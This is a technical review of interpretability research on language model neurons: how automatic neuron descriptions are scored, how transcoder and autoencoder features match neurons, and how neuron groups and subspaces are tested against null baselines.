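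On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert who spent under four minutes on each neuron. Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on descriptions much like the ones it was scoring, so they repeated the comparison with a larger model that had no such training. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, so the scores depend partly on the simulator. They also can't be compared directly with the 0.151 from 2023, because the models, texts and simulators all changed.

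*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that nobody knows how reliably one language model can predict another's activations. PRISM gives a unit several descriptions instead of one. *NeuronScope* (2026) similarly breaks a broad first description into separate concepts, groups them, and refines each using the neuron's activations. Several descriptions help when a neuron has several clear uses that no single phrase covers.

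### How hard are the negative examples?

Choi and colleagues scored each description on the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations and five random ones. This design penalises overly broad descriptions too little. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only in some contexts. If the description is just "stop", a simulator will predict activity on every "stop", but the description can still score highly.

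Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't". Each excerpt has 64 tokens, the 20 top excerpts each contain "don't stop" once, and the five random ones don't contain "stop" at all. If activations are either 0 or 1, the description "stop" predicts every token correctly and gets a correlation of 1. If we add 60 excerpts in which "stop" appears once without "don't", the neuron doesn't fire in any of them, and the correlation for the same neuron and description drops to about 0.50.

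Oikarinen and colleagues identify the same weakness in the common practice of showing people a neuron's top examples and asking whether a description fits them. For example, a neuron that fires on pets might be tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all three images that activate the neuron, so they do equally well on the top examples. Dividing the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the description by the number that do either gives 1 for "pet" but 0.5 for "animal".

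Only five of the 18 metrics they examined passed both of their tests, which check whether the score falls when a label becomes too narrow or too broad. The five were correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the measure just described), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation passed with uniform samples but failed with the mixture of top and random examples that Bills and colleagues used. Passing both tests is necessary for a good metric but not sufficient. The tests' designers also recommend testing a description on text that wasn't used to write it.

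Huang and colleagues had already tested the GPT-4 descriptions on new sentences and found serious errors. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates.

Top examples also cover only a small part of a neuron's activity. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions aren't representative of weaker activations, and that neurons with "bible" in their descriptions were sometimes active on text unrelated to the Bible.

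### Descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour

The strongest results so far come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and had AI agents experiment on its neurons before describing them. They then tested whether another model could use a description to predict when the neuron fires, simulate its activations, and write text that activates it.

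To test prediction, a judge model read the description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison. For a neuron that fires only on mentions of Colorado, the description "places in the Rocky Mountains" would do nearly as well as "Colorado", because few random passages mention either. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would be a much harder test. The 95% is still some evidence that the descriptions fit, because a neuron that often fired on text unrelated to its description would have lowered it.

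A judge with 95% accuracy can also have very low precision in ordinary text. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't, the neuron will fire in fewer than 2% of the passages where the judge predicts it will.

The simulation test measures whether a description captures the activity that the model's predictions depend on. Setting a neuron to zero makes the predictions worse, and replacing the zeros with simulated activations repairs some of the damage. Simulations from the descriptions of Tigges and colleagues repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, which is a smaller share of the total damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this could be repaired, repairing 73% of that would lower the loss by about 0.006. The simulation covers only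 strong activations, though Tigges and colleagues found that these have most of the effect on later layers.

In the last test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that fit the corpus only by coincidence would probably fail this test, because it wouldn't identify what activates the neuron. Even if a description passes, the neuron may also respond to other things.

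In the LessWrong reply *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but argues that the choice of text matters. One of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary web text may not work in those situations.

Even an accurate description of when a neuron fires can leave out what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that makes the model more likely to output "John". It does so in two seemingly unrelated cases, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's description in the Transluce database doesn't mention John.

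For practical searches, Shone and Dunlap therefore combined the automatic descriptions with the neurons' top examples and effects on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

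## Matching neurons to learned dictionary features

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn thousands of candidate features. Researchers can compare these features directly with neurons, without having to label or describe them first.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found dictionary features that no neuron resembled. In 2026, however, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the most active transcoder features are close copies of neurons.

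### Features that were not neurons

Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for their 512-neuron model. They examined in detail four features that respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). For each one, they checked whether the autoencoder had just reproduced a single neuron.

"Towards Monosemanticity" tested whether any single neuron matched its Arabic feature. It first examined the 20 texts that activated each neuron most. Only one neuron had an Arabic example in its top 20, and it had just one. The paper then examined the feature's direction. A feature identical to a neuron would have one nonzero coordinate, but this one had 27 coordinates with magnitudes of at least 0.1, and the three largest were negative. Finally, the paper correlated the feature's activations with every neuron's over about 40 million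 tokens. The most correlated neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic made up only a small fraction of its activity. For the base64 and Hebrew features, the highest correlations with any neuron were 0.18 and 0.1.

They trusted correlations more than coordinates because neurons differ in the scale of their activations, and because in earlier experiments they had occasionally found a similar neuron by correlation that they had missed using coordinates.

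Bricken and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to check, and they acknowledged that other features might correspond to single neurons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, tested a whole dictionary when he replicated the work on another one-layer model. About 4% of the features were well explained by one neuron and another 4% by two to ten. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

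Features were also easier to interpret than neurons. One of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant he couldn't form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. He saw examples from the full range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples alone. Features also matched their closest counterparts in a second model, trained from a different random seed, better than neurons did. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

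Anthropic later repeated the correlation test on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, comparing features from the middle of the model with all neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the features, the best neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and Anthropic concluded that these features had no strongly correlated neuron. A LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that 0.3 is remarkably high, because in its simulation with random activations, the best of many neurons didn't reach 0.02. A correlation of 0.3 is far too low for a match, but it suggests that the features and neurons are related. Random activations are an easy baseline to beat, though, since two units can correlate on real text just because both are more active in computer code.

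### When a transcoder feature counts as a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski came to the question through attribution graphs, which show the units that contributed to a prediction and the connections between them. They built some graphs from transcoder features and others from neurons, and noticed that the two kinds often contained nearly the same nodes. A feature in one graph and a neuron in the other would respond to the same text, promote the same tokens and have the same connections. They called such a feature a neuron feature.

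To count neuron features, they compared weights. For each transcoder feature, they looked for a signed neuron that met two conditions:

- the cosine similarity between the feature's read vector and the neuron's effective read vector (up + gate or up − gate) is above a threshold;
- the cosine similarity between their write vectors, with the sign taken into account, is above the same threshold.

The researchers chose the threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, by plotting the two similarities for every feature. In most transcoders, a tight cluster of features scored high on both, well apart from the rest. The best threshold for separating this cluster varied between 0.6 and 0.9 across transcoders, and they don't have a full explanation for this.

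A cosine similarity of 0.7 would be almost impossible between random vectors. The residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, and the closest of 20,480 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.08 with a given feature. But 0.7 is still well short of an exact match, because the two vectors are about 45 degrees apart and roughly half of the feature's squared length is perpendicular to the neuron's direction.

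A feature's activity also partly predicts the activity of its closest neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, when a feature was the most active one on a token, its closest neuron had a median rank of 12 among the layer's 10,240 neurons. For the 32nd most active feature, the median rank was about 250. A search restricted to the few dozen most active neurons would therefore find the counterparts of the most active features but miss many others.

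### Few features, many activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the criterion to 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the results for seven of them at a threshold of 0.7. The first two columns of numbers give neuron features as a percentage of all features in the dictionary, and the last two give the percentage of all feature activations that come from neuron features.

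| Model | Features, first half of layers | Features, second half | Activations, first half of layers | Activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 | 3.6 | 27 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6 | 7.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.5 | 10.7 | 12 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9 | 17.7 | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5 | 9.4 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 31.1 | 24 | 34 |

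In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, only 7.2% of features are neuron features, but they account for 53% of activations because they fire about 15 times as often as other features, on average. So most features in the dictionary have no matching neuron, but about half of those active on a typical token do.

A feature could fire constantly and have little effect, so attribution graphs are a better guide to importance than frequency. In the last third of layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in these graphs for every transcoder tested except one, where the figure was about 38%. For Gemma 3 4B, the share stayed near 60% even when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the ten most influential features per token. In the first third of layers, the share was never above 33%, and it fell as they removed the less influential features.

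The difference between early and late layers fits the finding that neurons in early layers respond to many unrelated phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that a transcoder may be less likely to copy such neurons. This might also help explain why Bricken and colleagues, whose model had only one layer, found so few matches, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

The share of neuron features in the dictionary also rises with model size, from 3.6% to 17.7% in the later layers of the Gemma models. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the dictionaries all having about 262,000 features while the number of neurons per layer grows from 6,912 to 21,504. That can't fully explain the rise, because the number of neurons roughly triples while the share grows almost fivefold. Dictionary size still matters a lot. The Llama transcoder has a high share partly because it has only about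 32,000 features for 28,672 signed neurons.

The paper's summary that neuron features produce over half of activations in late layers is true of seven of the 13 transcoders by the measure in the table. The result depends on the threshold and the choice of layer. With a threshold of 0.6 and only the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the share of activations from neuron features rises from 43% to 74% for Gemma 3 12B and from 14% to 47% for Qwen 3 1.7B.

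Another test is to count how many neurons have a matching feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 features, 78% of neurons had at least one match, rising to 93% with 256,000 features and staying there with a million. These figures are based only on write vectors, which is a looser test than the one for neuron features. With a threshold of 0.9, coverage rose from 56% to 86% between the same two sizes. Nearly every neuron in this layer therefore has a similar feature, although most features don't resemble any neuron.

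Coverage was much lower in the one mixture-of-experts model they tried. The layer they chose in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, and a transcoder with 262,144 features represented only 25.6% of them, even though it had almost enough features to represent every neuron twice, once for each sign.

### Do the same features appear again?

If a feature reflects something real in the model, a second dictionary trained on the same layer should contain it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. When they trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but shouldn't be taken as a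 complete list of the features the model uses.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran this test on pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A TopK transcoder keeps only a fixed number of the most active features on each token. They counted a feature as recurring if its read and write vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run. Of about 262,000 features, 20,400 recurred. These included 89% of the neuron features (12,600 of 14,200) and about 3% of the other features.

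Larger dictionaries added few stable features. A dictionary with a million features had 22,000 stable ones, of which only 10,500 were neuron features. The stable features are therefore not just the layer's neurons, although Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that their total is close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons.

JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has a learned threshold and stays at zero below it, gave a very different result. At the same size of 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred, but the dictionary contained only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 features were stable without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain this group. It is a serious exception to their claim that only neuron features are stable, especially as most of the 13 published transcoders use JumpReLU. Paulo and Belrose had also found that the method matters, since TopK autoencoders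 depended more on the seed than ReLU ones.

A feature that doesn't recur may still reflect something in the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that unstable autoencoder features tend to lie in subspaces that do recur. For example, one run might describe a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The directions within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none would count as recurring under a threshold of 0.7.

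The same paper found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable features each have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. This supports giving stable features more weight, but it doesn't support treating unstable ones as noise.

### Agreement with the layer's Jacobian

A transcoder could produce the right outputs in a different way from the MLP it imitates. To check for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the two. A layer's Jacobian at a given input is a matrix of numbers that shows how much each output coordinate would change if each input coordinate changed slightly. For a layer of ReLU neurons, it is a sum over the active neurons:

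J = w₁r₁ᵀ + w₂r₂ᵀ + …

The entry of each term wᵢrᵢᵀ in row p and column q is the p-th coordinate of the write vector times the q-th coordinate of the read vector. A gated neuron still contributes one such term, but its effective read vector depends on the input. A transcoder's Jacobian is the same kind of sum, taken over its active features. To compare two Jacobians, one flattens each into a vector and takes the cosine similarity.

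Comparing Jacobians can reveal differences that don't appear in the outputs. In the earlier example, two units read different coordinates whose values are always equal. If the units shared a write vector, their outputs on real text would be identical, but their Jacobians would have a cosine similarity of zero.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In late layers, an equal number of the MLP's own strongest neurons matched or beat the whole transcoder.

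Neuron features score high partly because of how they are defined. The similarity between two terms of the sum is the product of their read and write similarities, so a feature that passes the 0.7 threshold for both has a similarity of at least 0.49 with its neuron's term. The low score for the other features is more informative, because if they stood for combinations of several neurons, they should still have improved the agreement with the MLP, but they barely improved it.

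The Jacobian describes only very small changes, though, and includes changes in directions real inputs may never take. Standard transcoder training rewards the right outputs on real text but doesn't penalise wrong responses to artificial changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the transcoders respond correctly to larger interventions.

### How far features move during training

Training normally starts each feature with a random read vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these starting vectors with the final ones. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, the median cosine similarity between the two was near zero for neuron features, meaning that training had almost completely changed their direction. For the other features the median was 0.48, and many were above 0.8. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as evidence that the other features are somewhat arbitrary, which would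 explain why so few recur when training uses a different seed. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most features that were still active had moved far from their starting vectors, whether or not they matched a neuron.

The random part of a read vector left over from initialization can also keep a feature from matching a neuron. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to every neuron's read vector. If a feature still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, its similarity to a neuron can be at most about 0.6, because the squares of the two similarities can't add up to more than about 1. The feature would fail the 0.7 threshold even if the learned part of its read vector had exactly the same direction as the neuron's.

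Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tried initializing the read vectors from neurons. They set each one to the effective read vector of a randomly chosen signed neuron, added a little noise, set the write vector to zero and trained as usual. After training, 92% of features had a read vector with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron's, compared with 11% when the read vectors were initialized randomly.

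The write vectors are harder to assess. The paper's text reports a similar rise, from 12% to 93%. But in its plot of a run with 32 active features per token, only about 30% of features met the full criterion of matching the same neuron on both sides at a threshold of 0.6, compared with 8% after a random start.

The two kinds of dictionary reproduced the layer's output about equally well. With 32 active features per token, the one with random starts missed 19.5% of the variance, and the one with neuron starts missed 20.9%. Since the model was the same in both cases, the number of features that match neurons depends partly on how researchers train the dictionary. A low count is therefore weak evidence that the model's features aren't neurons. A high count is also weak evidence that they are, because a feature that starts at a neuron may match it simply because training didn't move it away.

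### Line positions and the word "red"

Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied features with a known role. Some units respond at particular distances from the start of a line, which helps a model predict where the line will break. They searched Gemma 3 4B for these units by wrapping passages from *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and recording each unit's average response at each position.

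The eight features mentioned earlier have the cleanest peaks in layer 20. Seven of them each followed a single neuron's curve, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.98, and most of the seven also had matching weights. The eighth feature's curve was less sharply peaked. It correlated above 0.7 with the response curves of 462 neurons, but none of those neurons had a matching read vector. Smooth curves correlate easily, so similar curves alone are weak evidence of a match.

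The share of neuron features also depended on which features were counted. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for having a peak, and only 27 of them (19%) were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider that test too loose because it accepts any single bump in the curve. They also found that most of the transcoder features relevant to addition in Llama 3.1 8B were neuron features, as were most of the eight clean features.

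For the word "red", the dictionary seems to add something beyond the individual neurons. Three neurons are active in layer 22 when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". In one transcoder, the features involved in the prediction were just copies of these three neurons. But another transcoder had three features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red", and only one of them was a neuron feature.

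The write vector of one of the other two was close to a combination of four neurons:

0.68 × (red, transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + 0.15 × (rid, rig, rip) + 0.09 × (R)

The labels in brackets show roughly what each neuron responds to. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's write vector, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. "Transparent" activates the first neuron but isn't a colour, so the second neuron helps tell the two meanings apart. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons. The evidence comes from one prompt, and a search for "red" in the first transcoder would have missed it.

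### Where dictionaries still do better

Dictionary features have their clearest advantage over neurons at weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this with sort tests, in which a judge model receives ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then assigns one further excerpt to one of the two units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations.

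This helps reconcile the 2023 and 2026 results. Bricken and colleagues judged neurons over their whole range of activations and found them hard to interpret, while the 2026 comparison mostly covers strong activations. Some of the dictionary's advantage may come from ignoring weak activity, since a neuron feature typically fires only a third as often as its neuron. For a fair comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping only the 64 or so strongest signed neurons on each token.

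Transcoders also reproduce a layer's output more accurately than the same number of neurons, but neurons can do better at preserving the model's final predictions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons and added a trained linear correction, the predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders. They infer that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour. However, the comparison favours the neurons, because they trained the correction partly to match the original predictions, which standard transcoder training doesn't do.

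In the test on 1,500 phrases, dictionaries were also far better at isolating two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are nevertheless unsure how far the original model represents the phrase and colour features that transcoders find. Their study is also limited to base models and mostly English text, examines strong activations on single tokens, and uses automated measures of interpretability without systematic human evaluation. The main results come from dense models, while most leading open models now use mixtures of experts.

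## Matching neurons to groups of hidden dimensions

The tests so far compare a neuron with one label or one dictionary feature, but some features take up several dimensions. A neuron writes along a single line, so it can match only part of such a feature. Researchers can instead test whether the neuron belongs to that group of dimensions, either because its read or write vector lies mostly inside the group or because the neuron regularly fires with the group's other members.

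The simplest way to propose groups is to cut the residual stream into fixed blocks, such as coordinates 1 to 64 and 65 to 128. Researchers have also trained methods to find subspaces, clustered the directions in sparse autoencoders, looked for neurons that fire together, and inferred groups from a network's weights.

### Features that need more than one dimension

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. For example, a two-dimensional feature for the location of a place might be two independent features, latitude and longitude. A feature with one dimension per dog breed is also reducible, because only one breed is present at a time. The circle of weekdays can't be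 split in either way. If you know the horizontal coordinate of a point on a circle, at most two vertical coordinates are possible, so the horizontal and vertical coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this.

A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many directions, each for a short arc, because training rewards it for using few directions at a time. Suppose seven directions, one for each day of the week, are evenly spaced around a flat circle. Neighbours are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart and have a similarity of −0.90. The paper's simplest clustering method links every pair of directions whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treats all directions connected by a chain of links as one cluster. With a threshold of 0.5, all seven directions form one cluster, although most pairs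 are far apart.

The method then rebuilds activations from one cluster at a time and measures how reducible the resulting shape is. Of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on this measure. In Mistral 7B, changing the weekday within the plane found by clustering shifted the model's answers nearly as much as changing it within a circle fitted to labelled examples. The search found few other multi-dimensional features that people could interpret. Such features may be rare, most may have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may miss them.

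### Learned subspaces and fixed blocks

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) starts from features that exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "under", so a model can pack all the possible previous tokens into one small subspace with little interference. Position in the text varies independently of the previous token, so it should get its own subspace.

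The method rotates the residual stream, splits the rotated coordinates into groups, and adjusts the rotation until each activation lies close to its nearest neighbour within each group. If two groups still carry too much information about each other, the method merges them. In a toy network that stored two families of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it separated the families almost perfectly and assigned six dimensions to each.

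To test a real model, they used five pieces of information that earlier work had located in GPT-2 Small, such as the previous token. They swapped the contents of one group at a time between two inputs and measured how concentrated the effect was. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every group has the same effect and close to 1 if a single group has nearly all of it. All the groupings in the table have the same group sizes.

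| How the groups were chosen | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Blocks of unrotated coordinates | 0.21 |
| Blocks after a random rotation | 0.21 |
| Principal components, in two orders | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Clusters of autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Learned rotation | 0.71 |

Huang and Hahn count anything above 0.6 as satisfactory. The 0.71 is somewhat inflated, because they picked the training settings that did best on these same tests. They made no such choice for the top two rows, where fixed blocks of coordinates did no better than random ones.

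This is expected, since the residual stream has no privileged basis. Training with Adam can make single coordinates somewhat special, but their order doesn't affect the training. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that reordering the coordinates made no difference to Adam's result on a small matrix-fitting task. So even if coordinate 17 means something by itself, nothing about the training algorithm ties it to coordinate 18. Anyone who proposes fixed blocks needs a separate reason to think the coordinates in a block belong together.

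There is some evidence that single coordinates carry meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each coordinate of one model's residual stream to the coordinate of another model that correlated with it best, then scored the pair on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 when they randomly rotated the stream. The difference is tiny, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation they could find did far better than the original axes, so they call the axes "partially canonical".

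Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, make a stronger case for raw coordinates. They define a group as the set of coordinates whose signs tend to stay the same across tokens for one concept, such as animals or emotions. The share of a group's coordinates with the expected sign picked out the concept's tokens with an average AUC of at least 0.995 (0.5 is chance) in each of the four language models they tested. The best single coordinate scored about 0.87. For random sets of 50 tokens, the best coordinate still reached about 0.65 because it was selected from thousands.

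These results don't support fixed blocks, because Nalagatla and colleagues choose the coordinates separately for each concept from anywhere in the stream. The random token sets test only whether a concept is real. If a concept's direction is spread over hundreds of coordinates, many of those coordinates will have informative signs, and the same could well be true after a random rotation.

### Neurons that fire together

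A group can also consist of neurons inside an MLP layer. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, find such groups with a technique called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation:

1. Run the model on a text and record the layer's activations in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token.
2. Choose a number of groups, k, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A, so that A ≈ ZY. Each column of Z is a group, meaning a list of positive or negative weights on the neurons. Each column of Y gives the strength of every group on one token, and these strengths can't be negative.
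3. Start with random values, then alternate between finding the best Z for the current Y and improving Y for the current Z.
4. In each column of Z, keep only the few percent of weights that are largest in size, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer with three neurons has a "weekday" group with weights (1, 1, 0) and a "Monday" group with weights (0, 1, −1). On a token where the two groups have strengths 2 and 1, the neurons' activations are (2, 3, −1). The algorithm gets only activations like these, for thousands of tokens, and has to work out the groups and their strengths. Neuron 2 belongs to both groups, which the method allows.

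Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each group from the tokens on which it was strongest, then write sentences that fitted the description and neutral ones. In most layers, over three quarters of the groups responded more to the fitting sentences, about as good a result as published sparse autoencoders get. They also amplified each group while the model continued the words "I think that", and had a language model judge whether the text expressed the concept and was still fluent. The groups did better than autoencoder features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples.

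In GPT-2 Large, the groups for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has some of its own. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names, before the final conversion to probabilities, by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. The two exceptions were between neighbouring days. Thursday's neurons also raised Wednesday's score by 0.6, and Saturday's raised Sunday's by 0.7. A search for a single Monday neuron would find only part of this arrangement, because the model's preference for "Monday" depends on both the shared neurons and Monday's own.

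The main experiments used 100 groups per layer, and Shafran and colleagues never used more than 400. It isn't clear whether the method would still work with the many thousands of features in a large dictionary.

### Overlapping codes in the weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) looks for groups of neurons using only the weights, without running the network. Its hypothesis, feature channel coding, is that a network represents each feature with a set of neurons, called the feature's code, and sends all the inputs needed to compute the feature to that set.

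They trained a network with 16 on-off inputs and 16 hidden neurons on a formula made of eight pairs of inputs. The right answer is "true" if both inputs in at least one pair are on. For inputs 3 and 11, the trained network uses neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each of these computes roughly

ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b)

where b is a threshold that one input alone can't overcome. The codes overlap. Inputs 9 and 13 use neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, and inputs 5 and 12 use neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15, so neuron 6 serves all three pairs.

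The overlap creates false alarms, but the network can tolerate them. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, so turning on just those two should give "false". They activate only two neurons that both pairs use, 0 and 4, compared with six neurons when inputs 3 and 11 are on. Neuron 3 also fires when inputs 3 and 4 are on, which pushes the output towards "false".

A simple algorithm can recover the formula from the weights. It arranges the first layer's weights in a table with one column per input and one row per neuron, and drops the minus signs. It then pairs each input with the one whose column correlates most with its own. This almost always recovered every pair, as long as the network was trained on enough examples to learn the formula well.

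Adler and colleagues also trained networks on formulas whose clauses each required four inputs to be on. For each clause, they counted the neurons that had positive weights on all four inputs and pushed the output towards "true". The trained networks had more of these neurons than networks with random weights. With 32 inputs, 32 neurons and 32 clauses, a network could have at most about two such neurons per clause, and the trained networks reached that limit. Errors began when there were about as many clauses as neurons.

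The eight-pair network had twice as many neurons as pairs, so each pair could have had its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that the codes overlapped anyway because far more solutions have overlapping codes than separate ones, which makes training more likely to reach an overlapping one, but they haven't proved this. Nearly all their evidence comes from small networks trained on logical formulas, where the researchers know the right features in advance. Nobody has a list of the right features for a language model to check the codes against.

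### How much of a neuron lies in a group

When a group is a subspace of the residual stream, the neuron's weights show directly how much of it lies inside. Let w be the neuron's read or write vector, and let P be the projection onto group g, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the group and removes the rest. The neuron's share is

s = |Pw|² / |w|²

For example, if the stream has four coordinates, the group consists of the first two, and w = (3, 3, 1, 1), then s = 18/20 = 0.9. The square root of s is the cosine similarity between w and the closest direction in the group, so a cosine threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a share of 0.49. If the groups are perpendicular and together span the whole stream, each neuron's shares add up to 1.

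A random direction also has some share in every group, which gives a null baseline. One can draw a random direction by taking each of its d coordinates from a normal distribution. Its share in a group of k dimensions is then the sum of k squared coordinates divided by the sum of all d. This ratio follows a Beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2, and

mean = k/d

variance = 2k(d − k) / (d²(d + 2))

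Suppose we divide the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream into 64 groups of 64. The share of a random direction's squared length that lies in a given group has a mean of 64/4,096 = 0.0156 and a standard deviation of about 0.0027. A neuron with a share of 0.05 in a group chosen in advance is more than 12 standard deviations above the mean, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But 95% of the neuron's squared length still lies outside the group, which is far too much for a match.

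Real weights aren't random directions either. Suppose one coordinate of the stream has unusually large weights and accounts for 10% of a neuron's squared length. If the rest is spread evenly, the neuron's share in the block containing that coordinate is about 0.11, or 36 standard deviations above the mean. That high share comes from a single coordinate and isn't evidence about the other 63 in the block. One can check for this by shuffling the coordinates into new blocks and recalculating the shares. If the shares are equally high in the shuffled blocks, they don't depend on the original grouping.

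### Why an assignment always finds pairs

With a table of shares for every neuron and group, it is tempting to use an assignment algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. But such an algorithm returns a complete pairing for any table, including one filled with noise. The shares below are typical of random directions:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
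| Neuron A | 0.016 | 0.013 | **0.019** |
| Neuron B | **0.018** | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Neuron C | 0.014 | **0.017** | 0.016 |

The best assignment, in bold, pairs each neuron with the group where its share is largest, and no two neurons have the same group. The average share in these pairs is only 0.018, barely above the 0.0156 expected by chance, so the correspondence is weaker than it looks.

A pairing is therefore evidence of a match only if its total score is higher than the totals that the same algorithm gets for random groupings of the same sizes. If the real grouping scores higher than all of 1,000 random ones, the neurons and the groups are probably related in some way. This doesn't validate each pair, because a few strong pairs can raise the total while the rest are noise.

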